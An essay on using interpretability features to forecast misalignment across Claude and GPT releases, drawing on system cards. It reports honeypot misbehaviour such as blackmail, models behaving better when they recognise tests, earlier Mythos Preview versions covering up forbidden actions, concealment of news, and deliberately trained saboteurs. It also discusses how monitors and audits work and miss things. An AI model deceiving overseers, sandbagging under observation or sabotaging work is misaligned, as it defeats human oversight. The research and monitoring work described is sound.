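One correct forecast could be luck. A coin flip would get one yes-or-no prediction right half the time but five in a row only 3% of the time, so the researcher would need several training sets, including some for which the forecast is that nothing will happen. The feature should also beat simpler forecasts, such as a trend in model size alone or an extrapolation from rare bad answers. Two practices from Bonás and colleagues are worth copying. They used separate scenarios to build the direction, choose the layer, choose the strength and run the final test. They also estimated uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related requests rather than single answers, because their 800 responses per condition came from only 19 such groups.

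The Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters would be suitable for a rehearsal, but not for a blind test of bad medical advice, because Chua and colleagues have already published a misalignment rate for the largest. A linear map can't solve this problem, since fitting it requires activations from the larger model. If the larger model does not exist yet, the researcher can settle only the passages, the measurements and the predicted numbers in advance, and can't confirm that the directions match until the model is available.

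## What developers report about internal features from one release to the next

Outside researchers can practice forecasting on open models, but only the developer of a closed model can read its activations. Anthropic publishes some of these measurements in its system cards, the test reports that accompany new Claude models. In the cards for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it describes features for deception, harmful AI characters and, most often, recognizing tests. Some of these features changed a lot during a single model's training, but Anthropic does not track any of them from one release to the next.

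### Two checkpoints of Sonnet 4.5

For Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint. They confirmed that it worked about equally well on other checkpoints, then used it to compare an early checkpoint with the final model. This check makes it less likely that the changes they measured came from drift in the feature directions.

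The researchers ran both checkpoints on four sets of honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence or blackmailing someone. A feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on two of the sets, and ranked third and fifth on the other two. Features barely changed on ordinary pre-training documents. For one set, they measured only the prompts, so the rise there can't come from the model's own remarks about tests. However, Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios very similar to that set, and the feature may partly reflect familiarity with them.

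Two of the features that became less active are closer to the toxic persona. One activates when an AI writes as a mystical and often harmful character, and the other activates on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic thinks this decrease suggests a real improvement in alignment. Misbehavior also fell, from occasional at the early checkpoint to none in 100 honeypots for the final model, though the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With only two checkpoints, we can't tell whether the feature activity or the misbehavior fell first.

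The final model also called the scenario a test in more than 80% of those honeypots, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the tests. To check this, the researchers steered it away from 14 directions related to fiction or testing, one at a time. The most effective direction raised misbehavior to 8–9%, while steering away from ten random features produced none. The previous release, Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time without any steering. Recognizing tests therefore seems to explain some of the improvement in Sonnet 4.5, though steering may not have fully suppressed this recognition.

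For a warning system, it matters more whether the features predict misbehavior without steering. The researchers had the early checkpoint, which still sometimes misbehaved, respond ten times to each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that did not mention a test, four features for fake content and AI safety topics predicted misbehavior only weakly, and even less well when measured on the prompt alone. The test-awareness directions in open models showed the same gap between steering and prediction.

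Anthropic also compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 directly, using a method that requires no matched features. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the method exaggerates the difference between the two models' scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose a response can begin in only two ways, by calling the scenario a test or by starting the task. If the old model scores the first option 4 points below the second, it calls the scenario a test 1.8% of the time. If the gap is 2 points in the new model, the rate is 11.9%. Amplification with α = 1 closes the gap and raises the rate to 50%. In the real comparison, amplification made remarks about tests more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response. This could help a developer find a tendency too rare to appear in ordinary samples, but it can't measure how common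 the tendency is.

### A new dictionary for Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025 and trained a new SAE for it, with about 3 million features. It had also removed the parts of training that it suspected had taught Sonnet 4.5 to look for tests, including all honeypot scenarios. A difference in features between the two models could therefore come from the new training, the new SAE or both.

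The researchers chose a set of features by hand and monitored them on transcripts from reinforcement learning. Activation of the features for deception and test awareness did not rise substantially, but the model's remarks about tests became more common during training and ended at about the same level as in Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence against the monitored features being precursors of those remarks, but it isn't decisive, because activation may have risen only on the tests that prompted the remarks and not on the training transcripts.

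The UK government's AI Security Institute compared an early checkpoint of Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5. Without written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 spontaneously mentioned a test in 26.5% of responses and Opus 4.5 in 12.7%. With reasoning, the shares were 36.3% and 17.1%. But when the testers asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate. Counting only spontaneous remarks would have made the newer model seem worse at recognizing tests, which is a good reason to want an internal measurement.

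One feature drew attention to omissions that a reader might miss. During an audit, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fake news that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. It answered the user's question without mentioning the news. A feature for holding back one's true thoughts was active, along with one for ignoring prompt injections, which are instructions planted in outside text to take control of a model. Anthropic found the same pattern in other transcripts. It had trained the model to ignore prompt injections, but the model seemed to represent doing so as concealment. The concealment feature did not come before the behavior, because the model was already leaving things out.

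A second feature, for fraud and deception, was active when users asked the model to play a human character, even when the role-play was harmless practice for call-center staff. If such a feature is more active in a newer release, that might only be because the newer model had processed more role-play.

### Changes of method from Opus 4.6 onward

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again compares SAE features at several checkpoints. During training, features for AIs in science fiction and for AIs explaining their own nature became less active on honeypots, while features for factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. Anthropic found no particularly concerning pattern and contrasted this with the "dramatic increase" in test awareness in Sonnet 4.5.

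The researchers stopped using SAE features for steering and used only directions from contrasting prompts, which they built at every layer instead of just the middle one. Steering away from one of the four directions moderately increased misbehavior in automated audits, to a level above unsteered Opus 4.5 but below Sonnet 4.5. Misbehavior on honeypots stayed near zero.

They also tried to measure test awareness that the model did not put into words. They used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in ordinary language, on 50 random tokens from each response to a blackmail scenario. If any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, the response counted as aware. By this measure, awareness was very common. Steering almost eliminated explicit remarks about tests, but the oracle still detected awareness fairly often. This rule can overcount awareness, though. If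 the oracle wrongly mentioned a test on 1% of tokens, independently, 39% of responses would count as aware even if none were.

Anthropic expanded its monitoring with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It describes monitoring activations on reinforcement learning transcripts at a large scale. According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the model's system card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts and checked features representing concepts such as reward hacking, deception and test awareness. Anthropic applied similar methods to Opus 4.7 later that month.

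Earlier versions of Mythos Preview occasionally covered up actions they were not supposed to take. A forum post that reproduces text from the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion that were active during these episodes. Anthropic has seen no clear cover-ups by the final model. The features' activity helped show that the earlier versions represented their actions as deceptive, but it coincided with the deceptive reasoning. To know whether the features could have served as a warning, we would need to know how active they were in earlier versions before any cover-up, and on transcripts without one.

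Figures for unspoken test awareness also depend on what the researchers count. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the outside summary, reports it in about 6.5% of turns in Mythos Preview's audits. The summary's overview, *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports it in about 29% of transcripts. Both figures could describe the same data, since a transcript of five independent turns, each with a 6.5% chance of showing awareness, would have about a 29% chance of including at least one such turn. If this card counted turns and the next counted transcripts, awareness would seem to have more than quadrupled even if it hadn't changed.

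For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic introduced new measurements of test awareness and reported internal signs that the model recognizes some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, according to Anthropic, although it improves on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment. Even the models' outputs can be hard to compare. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, notes that Anthropic found more remarks about tests in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, while Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result.

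| Release | Internal finding | Behavior | Change in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Fake-content features rose and harmful-AI features fell during training | Misbehavior fell to 0 of 100 honeypots; remarks about tests rose | Starting point |
| Opus 4.5 | No substantial rise in deception or test-awareness features | Remarks about tests rose during training | New SAE; no honeypots in training |
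| Opus 4.6 | Features for science-fiction AIs fell on honeypots | Overall misbehavior similar to Opus 4.5 | Steering at all layers; activation oracle |
| Mythos Preview | Concealment features active during cover-ups by earlier versions | No clear cover-ups by the final model | Automated monitoring of training transcripts |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the model recognizes reckless actions as transgressive | Alignment slightly behind Mythos Preview | New measurements of test awareness |

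### How close the releases come to a series

Each row of the table describes a separate study of a different model. On some honeypots, for example, fake-content features rose in Sonnet 4.5 and a feature for narrative storytelling rose in Opus 4.5. Both models may have come to treat the scenarios as made up, with their SAEs splitting that tendency into different features, or the features may have little in common. Anthropic has not published a test of whether they match, such as a comparison of the texts on which each is most active.

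The closest thing to a continuous measurement is a direction that Anthropic built from the same pair of sentences for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It contrasts "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with a sentence in which the AI is simply having a conversation. In Opus 4.6, this was the direction that increased misbehavior in the audits. Researchers could repeat the procedure in each model and compare how far a fixed set of prompts projects onto the direction.

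Anthropic reports how steering with this direction changes behavior, but not how active the direction is in successive models. The steering results are also hard to compare across releases because the method changed. The added vector was a quarter of the average activation length at the middle layer of Opus 4.5, but a tenth of it at every layer of Opus 4.6, and it isn't obvious which intervention is stronger. Anthropic could make the results easier to compare by also testing each new method on the previous release.

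This evidence doesn't rule out that some developer has a continuous series. Anthropic may keep one privately, and its system cards don't cover what OpenAI or Google DeepMind measure in their own models.

### The assistant axis

Researchers could more easily follow a quantity they can define in every release than a feature from one dictionary. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues propose a possible candidate, based on three open models. They link a chat model's default character to a single direction in its activations. The usual Assistant is at one end, and a model moves away from it as it takes on other characters. Some prompts are designed to cause this shift, but it can also happen during certain ordinary conversations.

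The Assistant axis has an advantage over an "evil" vector because nobody has to guess which bad character might appear. OpenAI's finding that assistant features weaken in misaligned versions of GPT-4o suggests that distance from the Assistant could help detect misalignment. But like the persona vectors, this measure could shift during harmless role-play.

Comparing releases would require a common scale. One option is to set the average position during role-play to 0 and the average position of ordinary assistant answers to 1:

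relative position = (test average − role-play average) / (assistant average − role-play average)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first release averages 4 for role-play, 10 for assistant answers and 8.5 on the test conversations. Its relative position is (8.5 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.75. The next release averages 10, 30 and 22, so its relative position is (22 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.60. The test average more than doubles, but the newer model's test conversations are relatively further from its assistant answers.

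The scale has a weakness, because developers deliberately change the Assistant between releases. If a new Assistant were itself slightly deceptive, its ordinary answers would still define the value 1, and the scale would not show the change. Researchers would also need a fixed reference, such as the same human-written examples of honest and deceptive assistants for every release. Lu and colleagues show that a model's position can shift within a conversation, but whether a shift between releases predicts misbehavior would need a separate test.

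### OpenAI's proposal for an early warning

In June 2025, OpenAI suggested that developers could use features like the toxic persona to watch for misalignment during training and to predict the effects of a fine-tuning dataset. It also suggested that they could identify features for good traits, such as candor, and check that these stay active. A warning would be valuable because brief retraining on good data had almost completely reversed the misalignment in GPT-4o.

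The post does not specify which level of activation should raise an alarm or how many false alarms a developer should expect. If a developer checked 200 features at 50 checkpoints, even a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm per check would produce ten false alarms on average in a healthy training run. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but delay or miss some real warnings.

Six months later, Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution method ranked the "provocative" feature first rather than the toxic persona feature, so it was still unsettled which feature to monitor. Neither post reports how active either feature was in a later OpenAI release.

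Anthropic's monitoring of training transcripts is the closest published practice to the proposal. In 2025 Anthropic recommended that examining a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release, but its published examples mostly explain past behavior rather than predicting future behavior.

### What the public documents leave out

Anthropic often ranks features by how much they changed, but a rank doesn't show the size of the change. The second-largest rise could be large in one model and trivial in another. Anthropic's researchers also select the most notable features from the top of each list. Outsiders can't check these choices or tell how many similar features barely changed.

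Another problem is that the graders were Claude models. One judged the activation oracle's descriptions for Opus 4.6, and an earlier one graded the audits of Sonnet 4.5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that agreement between such closely related models may reflect shared assumptions, and that Anthropic underestimates test awareness in Opus 4.8. If the grader also changes with each release, that change may account for part of an apparent trend.

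Most importantly, the documents don't include training runs known to produce harmless models, which would serve as a control for false alarms. Anthropic has already built suitable models for another purpose. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. A human auditor with an automated assistant classified all five correctly from about 2,100 transcripts per model. The automated assistant alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging across transcripts hid clear evidence in individual ones.

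An average feature activation could hide rare sabotage in the same way, so a monitor should also record the highest values. All five models derive from Sonnet 4.5, so an SAE trained for that model might work on them. Researchers could retrain the sabotaging models, save checkpoints, and see whether any feature's activation rises before the first act of sabotage but stays level in the harmless versions. Their method would also have to beat the human auditor, who needed less than two hours and no access to the activations.
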